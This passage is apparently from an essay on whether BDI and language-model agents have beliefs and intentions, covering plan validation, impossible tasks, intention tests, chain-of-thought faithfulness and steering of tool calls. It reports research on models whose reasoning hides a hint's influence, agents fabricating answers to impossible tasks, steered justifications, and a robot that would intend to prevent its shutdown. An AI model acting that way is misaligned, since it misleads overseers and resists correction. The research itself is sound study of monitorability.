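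The best reply is to accept the test. If an engineer replaces "blocked" with G0034 throughout the robot's program, the robot still stops at obstacles and the proof is still valid. G0034 appears when the sensors detect an obstacle, disappears when the obstacle is gone, and, together with the robot's goals, determines which plan the robot adopts. These facts justify calling it a belief about obstacles, and none of them depends on its name. The program that selects plans is also general, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, since it applies the same procedure to any goal and any belief.

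The reply works better for some symbols than for others. If the engineer connected G0034 to a light sensor by mistake, the proof would still hold, but the symbol would no longer stand for obstacles. Calling it a belief about obstacles therefore requires examining the sensors as well as the program. In Dennis's example, the symbol's only effect is to make the robot stop. On Dennett's view, we can therefore attribute only a very crude belief, much like the thermostat's.

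The names of goals and actions are more open to McDermott's complaint. In many BDI programs, a goal is just the name of an event that triggers a plan, and an action is the name of a piece of code. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, note that AgentSpeak(L), a widely used BDI language, doesn't explicitly represent what an action requires or achieves. A programmer could attach a plan for ordering pizza to the goal of attending a conference, and the program would not detect the mismatch.

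### Whether a plan is still a good one

Even a program with true beliefs and properly connected symbols can follow a bad plan. Stopping for an obstacle is sensible in a corridor but may be dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Practical arguments are defeasible, so anyone checking a plan also has to look for considerations that would overturn it.

The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed checking such arguments by asking critical questions. The argument stands for the time being, and fails if someone asks one of the questions and it has no good answer. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno give five questions for an argument from a goal to a means:

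- Does the person have other goals that conflict with this one?
- What other actions would achieve it?
- Which of these is the most efficient?
- Is the action actually possible?
- What else would happen as a result?

The agent that bought its user a £900 ticket passed Kenny's test because nobody had mentioned a budget. Walton's questions would lead the checker to ask whether the user has a budget and whether a cheaper ticket is available. But they include no rule for when to stop asking, and an agent that investigated every possible consequence would never buy anything. In *Practical reasoning in the deliberations of an intelligent autonomous agent*, Walton (2019) models such arguments with the Carneades Argumentation System software and argues that the more complex cases need a formal model of deliberation as a dialogue.

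An agent faces the same problem after it has adopted a plan. It can't re-examine the plan at every step, but it shouldn't ignore every new development. Researchers have studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. Cariani reports that in simulations by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, agents that reconsidered only after finishing a plan did better when the world changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

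Cariani thinks a fixed schedule is too crude, because what matters is what has changed and not how much time has passed. An agent could compare the overall value of each new option with that of its current plan, but this would take about as much work as deliberating from scratch. Cariani therefore proposes comparing only features that the agent can assess at almost no cost, such as price or distance. The agent should reconsider if a new option beats its current plan by more than a set threshold on at least one of them:

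d(new option) − d(current plan) > τ

Here d scores an option on one feature and τ is the threshold for that feature. Suppose an agent intends to book its user on a £90 train and would reconsider for a saving of more than £30. If a £40 coach becomes available, the agent compares the two properly. It may still choose the train because the coach takes seven hours.

This rule will sometimes miss a better plan. Another train might be £20 cheaper, be slightly faster and arrive a little closer to the venue without passing any one threshold. Cariani accepts that the rule must be imperfect, because a quick test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. The rule also covers only new options that would replace the current plan. If the agent learns that the organisers have cancelled the conference, it needs something like Cohen and Levesque's condition, which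 ends a commitment when the agent believes success is impossible. Cariani hasn't yet compared the proposal with its rivals in simulations.

### Adding a language model

A traditional BDI program can't proceed if nobody has written a plan for its situation. Ciatto and colleagues let a language model write the missing plan. When the agent has a goal but no applicable plan, the software sends the model a prompt that lists the agent's beliefs, goals and available actions and explains them in plain language. The model returns plans in a fixed format, and the software adds them to the agent's library. These plans may include new goals and beliefs, but not new actions.

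The researchers tested this with an agent that had to find its way home on a grid with obstacles and started with no plans. They ran it five times with each of four models from 2025. It got home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five runs are too few to rank the models, and much stronger ones are available now, but the results show that a plan can have the right format and still fail.

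Some guarantees still hold after this change. The agent starts a plan only when its stored beliefs meet the plan's conditions, and can use only the actions its programmer supplied. An engineer can still look up which belief and plan led to an action. Luckcuck and colleagues propose using such records to answer an operator's questions. If a rover in a nuclear waste store went to a different waypoint from the one planned, it could report that it had detected an obstacle on the way to the planned one.

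But a proof about the agent's choices covers only the plans that were in the library when the checker ran. One plan that Ciatto and colleagues give as an example of good output tells the agent to move towards an object if it can see one in a neighbouring cell. The plan doesn't check for an obstacle in that cell. If the agent could believe the cell contained both, it would choose to move towards an obstacle. An engineer who had already proved that the agent never does this would have to run the checker again, or justify the assumption that objects and obstacles never share a cell.

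Renaming could also change what an agent does if it uses a language model, whereas replacing "blocked" with G0034 changed nothing in the original robot. McDermott told people to ignore such labels, but a language model uses the names and descriptions to work out what a plan should do. It might write a different plan if they were meaningless or misleading.

It is safer to let the language model suggest plans and use fixed rules to decide whether to adopt them, as *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends. For example, the software could refuse any move into a cell that the agent believes is blocked. An engineer could verify that rule once, and it would apply to every plan the model wrote. She could also test each new plan against a formal description of the task, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) does for language-model agents.

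The rule can still produce a bad decision if the beliefs it uses are false. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, presents ChatBDI, a system in which a language model translates between users and a BDI program that makes the decisions. Proofs about those decisions can still hold, but a mistranslated message could give the program a false belief or the wrong goal.

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) go further and have the language model produce the beliefs, intentions and plans. Where possible, ordinary code checks whether a step is complete by looking for a stored value under the right name, such as "final_answer". This check reliably detects whether the value is there, but not whether it is correct. With a small language model, the agent correctly answered only 9.4% of 53 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants,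 with one attempt at each. The researchers mainly blame unreliable web searches and poor use of tools.

An agent built from a language model and tools has no list of beliefs for a model checker to read. Model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, as *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) notes, but language-model agents lack such models. In a small enough world, an engineer could fix the language model's randomness, give it a prompt for every possible situation and record what it does. This could prove that the agent never moves into a blocked cell, but not that it stops because it believes the cell is blocked.

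## Behavioural tests of plans and intended outcomes

Someone who can't read an agent's beliefs can still give it tasks and watch what it does. One kind of test checks whether the agent's steps would achieve its goal. Another changes the situation so that the outcome will happen without the agent's help, and checks whether the agent still acts.

### What makes a plan valid

Researchers in automated planning define a planning task by a set of possible states of the world (S), a set of actions (A), a transition function (γ) that gives the state each action leads to, a starting state (s₀) and a set of goal states (G). In some states the function gives no result for an action, which means that the action is impossible there. A plan is a list of actions a₁, ..., aₙ. It is valid if γ gives a next state at every step and the last state is in G:

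sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) for every step t, and sₙ ∈ G

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. A valid plan has three steps.

| Action | What it requires | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | truck and package both in Paris | package in the truck, truck in Paris |
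| Drive to London | truck in Paris | package in the truck, truck in London |
| Unload the package | package in the truck, truck in London | package in London |

If the truck drives first, the plan fails at the second step, because the package is still in Paris. If the plan leaves out the unloading, every action is possible but the package never leaves the truck. A program called VAL can make these checks automatically, one plan at a time, whereas model checking covers every run of a program.

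### How well language models plan

In October 2026, Oriol Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, which used VAL to check 1,800 attempts at 50 tasks. The tasks came from five domains: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. Ten of the tasks were impossible. The models received each task in ordinary English, without the formal version.

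In the offline tests, a model had to write out a whole plan or declare the task impossible. In the online tests, it acted through tools that let it inspect the current state or change it, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, solving 78% of the solvable tasks offline, when prompted to reason before answering, and 40% online.

The tasks were no harder online, because an online agent can look up the same description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The researchers prove that this would do at least as well as offline planning. But the agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action that was impossible at that point.

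These results provide little evidence about current agents. The four models tested were summer 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from early 2025. The researchers avoided models trained for long reasoning because they wanted to test prompting methods that others had designed for models without that training.

Newer models plan much better. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks, some of which needed more than 1,000 steps. They also used VAL to check the plans. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs, given half an hour per task, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

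Gemini's written reasoning showed that it had recognised some familiar puzzles from their structure alone, so memory may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved only from 141 to 134. All these tests were offline, so they don't show whether newer agents have also learned to gather information before they act.

### Why validation is only a form check

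VAL checks a plan using only the plan, the goal and the rules, so it gives the same result whether a model worked the plan out, remembered it from its training data or produced it by luck. A valid plan therefore shows that the actions suit the goal, but not that the agent had the goal or acted because of it.

Even as a check of form, validation differs from the check we would apply to a person's reasoning, because VAL uses the true state of the world, whereas a person reasons from what she believes. If an agent wrongly believes that it has loaded the package, driving to London follows from its premises, although the plan is invalid. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the models all the facts at the start, so in their study this difference matters mainly when an agent loses track of what it has done.

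Validity also allows useless steps, as Kenny's logic does. A plan is still valid if, after delivering the package, the truck drives back to Paris and on to London again. Researchers can detect such detours by comparing a plan with the shortest possible one. In the October study, 83% of the successful offline plans were as short as possible. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that newer reasoning models, especially Gemini 3.0, often find the shortest plan for stacking blocks. Short plans are some evidence that each step serves the goal, though a memorised plan can be short too.

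### Giving up on an impossible goal

The models in the October study recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (9%). They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

Cohen and Levesque define commitment so that it ends when the agent believes success is impossible. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists a related condition for intention, that an agent who intends an outcome believes it is possible. Someone who knows that a conference is full can wish to attend but can't intend to.

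Suppose an agent keeps submitting forms for a full conference. It may not have realised that no places are left, in which case it could have a real intention and a false belief. Or it may have realised this and carried on anyway, in which case nothing in it is working as an intention should. Validation can't distinguish these cases, but a developer could ask the agent whether any places are left and then see whether it submits another form.

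The 9% figure is mostly evidence of the first problem. About nine in ten online failures on impossible tasks ended with an impossible action, so those agents had no chance to learn from the failure and give up. The models were bad at working out in advance that a goal was impossible, but they might still have dropped it once they knew. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, proposes measuring commitment with an "intention quotient", which should stay high until the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is no longer feasible. Using this measure also requires a way to find out what the agent believes.

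Newer models aren't always better than older ones at recognising impossible tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made tasks impossible in four ways and measured how often models refused them:

| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
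| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |

GPT-5 refused all four kinds of task more often than GPT-4o did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also newer than GPT-4o, refused all four less often. GPT-4o did far better here than in the October study, where it recognised only 14 of 90 impossible cases. One likely reason is that a contradiction can be visible in the request itself, whereas a model may have to work through several steps to find that the only truck in a city is missing. Sun and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, which is less reliable than a formal validator.

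Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created impossible tasks by removing tools that every successful run had used. They told the models to stop if a task wasn't feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. Some of these tasks may still have been possible for a model that remembered the answer. The researchers read 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task, and in 91 the model had given an answer without calling the required tools.

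When one model made the plan and another carried it out, the error rate fell to 2.6% for the best pair. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a separate planning stage makes a model list what the task requires before it starts. So an agent's ability to drop a hopeless goal depends partly on how its developer arranges the models.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of what an action was for, which validation doesn't show. By the paper's definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it also guaranteed that outcome.

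Their example is Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. Suppose she gains 10 points if they grow and loses 1 point for the effort of watering. Watering also leaves a puddle on the floor, which she doesn't mind.

| Situation | Value of watering | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 9 | 0 |
| Growth guaranteed | 9 | 10 |
| Puddle guaranteed | 9 | 0 |

If the plants were certain to grow anyway, doing nothing would be at least as good for Alice as watering them, so she intended the growth. She would have no reason to stop watering if the puddle were certain to form anyway, so the puddle was a side effect. The same test shows that Petra intends to arrive in Paris and only foresees the global warming.

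The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine, because it would skip either step if someone else had already done it. If people might switch the robot off before it finishes, it also intends to prevent this.

Ward and colleagues refine the test in two ways. First, it can guarantee several outcomes together, because people often have several reasons for an action, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits, so the test has to guarantee all three. Second, the test must use the smallest set of outcomes that works, because otherwise the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, would count as intended.

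The other refinement accounts for chance by having the test guarantee an outcome only in circumstances where the agent's action determines whether it occurs. On rainy days, for example, the plants would grow anyway, so Alice doesn't intentionally cause their growth by watering them then.

The formal definition uses a causal model, which lists the relevant variables, how each depends on others and how likely the different circumstances are. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action from the information available. An agent following π intentionally causes an outcome in given circumstances if there is another policy π′ for which:

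E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y fixed in W)

U is the total value to the agent, and E is its average over the possible circumstances. Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome. For each variable in Y, W specifies the circumstances in which it is fixed at the value it would have had under π. For the outcome, these must include the given circumstances. No smaller Y or W may satisfy the inequality. In Alice's case, where Y contains only growth, the inequality is 9 ≤ 10.

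The causal model represents what the agent believes, so an agent can't intend a result it doesn't foresee. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he didn't intend this death. Like Davidson's climber, he wanted the result and caused it, but not for that reason.

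### Inferring intentions from changes in behaviour

An observer usually doesn't know what an agent values or believes. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which depends only on whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. For example, a developer could tell an agent that the organisers have already registered its user. If the agent then doesn't submit the form, this is evidence that it had been submitting the form to get the user registered. This replay tests the purpose of the submission, whereas replaying the task with open admission tests whether the agent responds to the registration rule.

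They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected value under every change to the situation. The agent must also be one that departs from its default policy only when it gains by doing so. For part of the proof, suppose that fixing the outcome makes the agent switch from π to π′, but that it didn't intend the outcome by the first definition. Then π must still be better than π′ after the change, since fixing the outcome at the value π would have produced doesn't alter the value of π. An optimal agent would therefore not have switched, which contradicts the assumption.

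Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It still ran to the far right when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it had intended to get the coin. Both agents would have looked equally successful on levels with the coin at the far right.

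Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. When a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin unless they were allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user said "banana" at the start but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

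These changes are consistent with an intention but don't require one. A model that only predicted a helpful assistant's words would also stop recommending an ambulance if one was already coming. Even a thermostat passes the behavioural test, since it leaves the heating off if a fire has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition could apply to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

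### Later uses of the definition

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into multiple-choice questions. In one, a user has a headache and the model can suggest a painkiller, rest or alcohol. If it suggests the painkiller, the researchers ask again, adding that the user has already taken one. The model passes if it now chooses a different helpful answer. GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored nearly perfectly.

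Other questions offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior whose job the user wants. A model counted as intending to spread the rumours only if it chose to do so when the superior's job was the only suitable one, and chose something else when it wasn't. No model did this consistently. Some Llama models often chose the unethical action in both cases, so they failed this test for intention but were no safer.

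The multiple-choice format means researchers no longer have to judge whether two free-text answers differ in a way that matters. But it also makes the test easier to pass without an intention. A model could get a perfect score on the headache questions by following a rule against recommending what the user has already done. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on questions it had written itself.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to a system's design instead of its choices. An outcome is intentional in this sense if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This may help establish what the designers intended, but designers can build a system to cause an outcome without the system itself having any intentions.

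### Whether the agent has to be optimal

Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is approximately robustly optimal because it adapts to many kinds of task. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that any agent that adapts well enough must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. But the proof that the two definitions agree covers only exactly optimal agents, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the assumption holds for language models.

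The planning results give a reason to doubt the behavioural test. GPT-4o, though a later model than GPT-4, rarely recognised impossible tasks and often attempted actions that a quick look would have ruled out. If an agent like this overlooks the message that its user is already registered and submits the form anyway, it fails the test even if it was trying to get the user registered. An agent can also pass merely because an irrelevant change of wording makes it do something else. Developers can reduce both problems by repeating the test with different wordings and adding irrelevant sentences of the same length as a comparison.

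Some people would say that intention doesn't require a causal model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition on which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. An agent might meet this definition without planning, if training had made an action more likely because that action led to the outcome. But the paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since such an agent has no model of its actions' effects.

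### Different beliefs and goals can predict the same choices

One of Ward and colleagues' own tests shows a deeper problem with the behavioural definition of intention. A user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text containing instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

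Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. In that case, its beliefs changed but its goals didn't, and it hadn't intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along, but the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Teaching the user may then have been intentional. Both explanations predict a translation the first time and a refusal the second.

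A further test would have the user say that they *don't* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 also refused then, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal better than the guaranteed outcome would. But the test wouldn't show whether the mention had changed GPT-4's beliefs or its goals.

A numerical example shows why such problems are hard to avoid. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to pay a non-refundable fee to put its user on a conference's waiting list. The most it will pay is the chance of getting a place multiplied by the value of attending.

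| | Chance of a place | Value of attending | Most the agent will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 90% | £100 | £90 |
| Second explanation | 30% | £300 | £90 |

The two explanations predict the same choice for every possible fee. To tell them apart, a developer could tell the agent that a place is now guaranteed. If the agent believes this completely, it will pay up to £100 on the first explanation and £300 on the second. If it stops at £100, that fits the first explanation, but it also fits the second if the agent hardly believes the message and now thinks the chance is one in three. So the developer can't learn the agent's values from this test without assuming something about how the message changes its beliefs. People who infer an agent's values from its moves in a grid world have to make similar assumptions.

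Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. But we may know neither a language model's beliefs nor its desires.

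Prompts can also change a model's beliefs, or seem to. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity. When they gave it more far-fetched roles, such as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, it almost always returned to its own identity when told that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the model may really believe the first kind of prompt but treat the second as fiction. A developer who adds a sentence to the prompt guaranteeing an outcome can't be sure whether the model will believe it or treat it as fiction.

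Behaviour can still rule out many explanations. Suppose the agent also has to choose between a hotel room that costs £80 whatever happens and one that costs £100 but is free to cancel. If it thinks its user has a 90% chance of a place, the expected costs are £80 and £90, so it should take the first room. At 30%, they are £80 and £30, so it should take the second. The choice reveals something about the agent's beliefs however much it values the conference, provided that it wants to save money.

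Several explanations may fit an agent's choices, however many we observe. Smith and colleagues, who take a view of belief like Dennett's, think there may be no fact about which is correct if the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about. For example, someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A deep theorist would expect the agent's internal states to settle at least some of these cases.

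Smith and colleagues also think that agents may be easier to interpret than chatbots, because an agent's actions can conflict with what it says. If an agent writes that a place is almost certain and then pays extra for a room it can cancel, a developer has reason to doubt what it wrote.

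## Experiments on whether actions follow from written reasoning

A developer who wants to know why an agent submitted a form can read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The basing check is a test of whether that reasoning is the inference that produced the submission. Researchers run it by changing the prompt, the written reasoning or the model's activations and measuring the effect on the action.

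### Causing, reporting and justifying

Written reasoning can cause an action, report what caused it, or give premises that would justify it. We expect a person's words to do all three when she thinks a decision through aloud, but a language model's text may do only some of them.

Suppose again that an agent's prompt contains a worked example ending in a registration. If the example alone causes the agent to register, a sentence it writes about the conference's rules would justify registering without causing it or reporting its cause. If the agent writes that it is copying the example, it reports the cause but gives a poor justification. The example could also lead the agent to argue that registration is required and then act on that argument. The written argument then causes the action and would justify it, but doesn't explain why the agent argued that way.

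Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call written reasoning faithful if it matches the computation that the model actually performed. Experiments on faithfulness measure different parts of this:

| Design | What the researchers change | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | the prompt, by adding a misleading clue | whether the text mentions the clue |
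| Error insertion | one step of the text | whether the error reaches the answer |
| Swap | the whole text | whether the action changes with it |
| Steering | the model's activations | whether the action changes, and how the text explains it |

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biased prompt could change a language model's answers without its written reasoning mentioning the bias. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave hints to models trained to reason at length. For some kinds of hint, the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence as little as 25% of the time.

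Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer in these cases for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

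So a developer who reads only an agent's final message may miss most of what the reasoning discloses. But a matching word is weak evidence that the text describes what caused the answer. A model might write that a professor favours B, reject the professor's view and choose B for another reason. Young also counts every wrong answer that matches the hint as influenced by it, though a model might have given some of these answers without the hint.

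Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, address the second problem by asking each question with and without the hint. One set of hints changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 35% of the time, and another set 16% of the time. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint. Hase and Potts then trained the first model to write reasoning that made these predictions accurate. To do well, it had to report correctly whether a hint had influenced its answer.

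Training raised the second model's score by about 35 points on a 100-point scale that combines its success at both tasks. The improvement didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

This training rewards accurate reports, but a model trained this way may still defer to the professor. It can therefore become better at reporting what caused its answers without becoming a better reasoner. It could even learn to write that the professor's opinion determined its answer without that sentence having any effect on the answer.

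### Predicting and steering a tool call

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a model's choice before the model had written any reasoning. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model read a request and a list of tools, wrote some reasoning, and either called a tool or didn't.

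The requests came from two collections. In the first, When2Call, the right response might be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't do the job. The researchers built the second from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combining simple requests that a tool could handle with requests that none could.

They recorded each model's activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these activations whether the model would call a tool. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 for three of the four model-collection pairs.

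To test whether this signal affected the choice, the researchers averaged the activations from cases with a tool call and subtracted the average from cases without one. Adding this vector should make the model more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it should make a call less likely. They tried three strengths on 100 new cases for each direction, model and collection. The table shows how often the model's choice flipped when it wrote reasoning first.

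| Model and collection | Direction of push | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | away from a call | 10% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | towards a call | 16% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | away from a call | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | towards a call | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | away from a call | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | towards a call | 3% | 13% | 21% |
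| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | away from a call | 9% | 27% | 58% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | towards a call | 29% | 52% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered the models with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task about true and false statements. This vector flipped no choices, so the flips in the table weren't just the result of disturbing the models.

Two larger language models then compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on a label for 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering towards a tool call flipped Qwen3-4B's choice. In 53 of these, they judged that the reasoning used invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, they judged that it acknowledged a good reason not to call the tool and then dismissed it.

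In one example, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward a tool call, it again noted that the tool didn't fit the request, but then treated it as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. When steered away from a call, the model invented less and hesitated more. In another example, it had all it needed to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but after steering, its reasoning turned to whether the user should have named the state, and it asked for more information.

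### Whether the choice was already made

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they begin to deliberate in text. Their probes show only that the choice can be predicted at that point, which is a weaker claim. If we know that a woman wants to attend a conference and that the conference requires registration, we can predict before she has thought about it that she will register, even though she may still have to reason her way to registering.

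The probe may have been detecting a premise rather than the model's decision. In the BFCL collection, whether the available tools fit the request largely determines what a sensible model will do, so a probe that detected the fit would predict most choices. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) makes this more plausible. It describes a probe trained on a model's activations after the prompt to predict whether a task needs a tool, which is different from whether the model will call one. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by checking, in cases where a model chooses badly, whether the probe's early prediction matches the mistake or the right answer.

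Later reasoning also seems to change some choices. The probe's predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Predictions from before the reasoning matched those from after it a little over 80% of the time, and less often for a larger model, gpt-oss-20b. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers interrupted the same model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move in a grid world. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

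The steering experiment doesn't isolate the early signal either. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action. Qwen3-4B can also answer without writing any reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest push towards a tool call flipped 29% of its choices without reasoning, compared with 62% when it reasoned first. Pushes away from a call flipped 18% without reasoning and 49% with it. This gap suggests that the text matters, but longer outputs also gave the vector more chances to act, so the comparison doesn't show that the text carried the effect. A better test would steer the model only while it reads the prompt, and then supply the reasoning it wrote in an unsteered run.

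The same doubt applies to the invented justifications. The judges saw only the texts, so they couldn't tell whether the model had decided to call the volume tool and then made up a justification, or had reasoned badly and acted on the result. Even if steered models do make up justifications afterward, ordinary ones may not. Someone whose arm moves because a surgeon has stimulated her brain might make up a reason for moving it, but most of her other movements could still have the reasons she gives.

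Still, models seem to have an internal signal that helps control whether they call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that adding or subtracting a similar vector caused or prevented calls for web searches, database queries and emails, and that this method also worked in longer tasks with several tools, across seven models. These experiments test whether an agent calls a tool at all. An agent could lean towards calling one as soon as it reads the prompt and still need its written reasoning to work out which form to submit.

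### Actions that follow swapped reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, used a task in which the prompt doesn't directly state the right action. An agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. It sees at the start which files are locked. From time to time a background program switches a file's lock and announces which file it switched, but not whether the file is now locked. To act safely, the agent has to combine the starting state with every switch since.

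The agents ran on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning before each command, 1.4% to 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. Without reasoning, 22.8% did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 3.4% to 4.8% with reasoning and 15.2% without.

The researchers then took 400 saved prompts for each model and varied the text just before the command. The table shows the share of attempts that broke the rule.

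| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of which files are locked | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage is based on only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large. The results with dots rule out the idea that the model only needed more computation before answering. The correct table gives the agent the fact it needs, yet the agent often moves a locked file anyway. This result is especially relevant to practical inference because it shows that an agent can be given the right premise and still fail to draw the conclusion.

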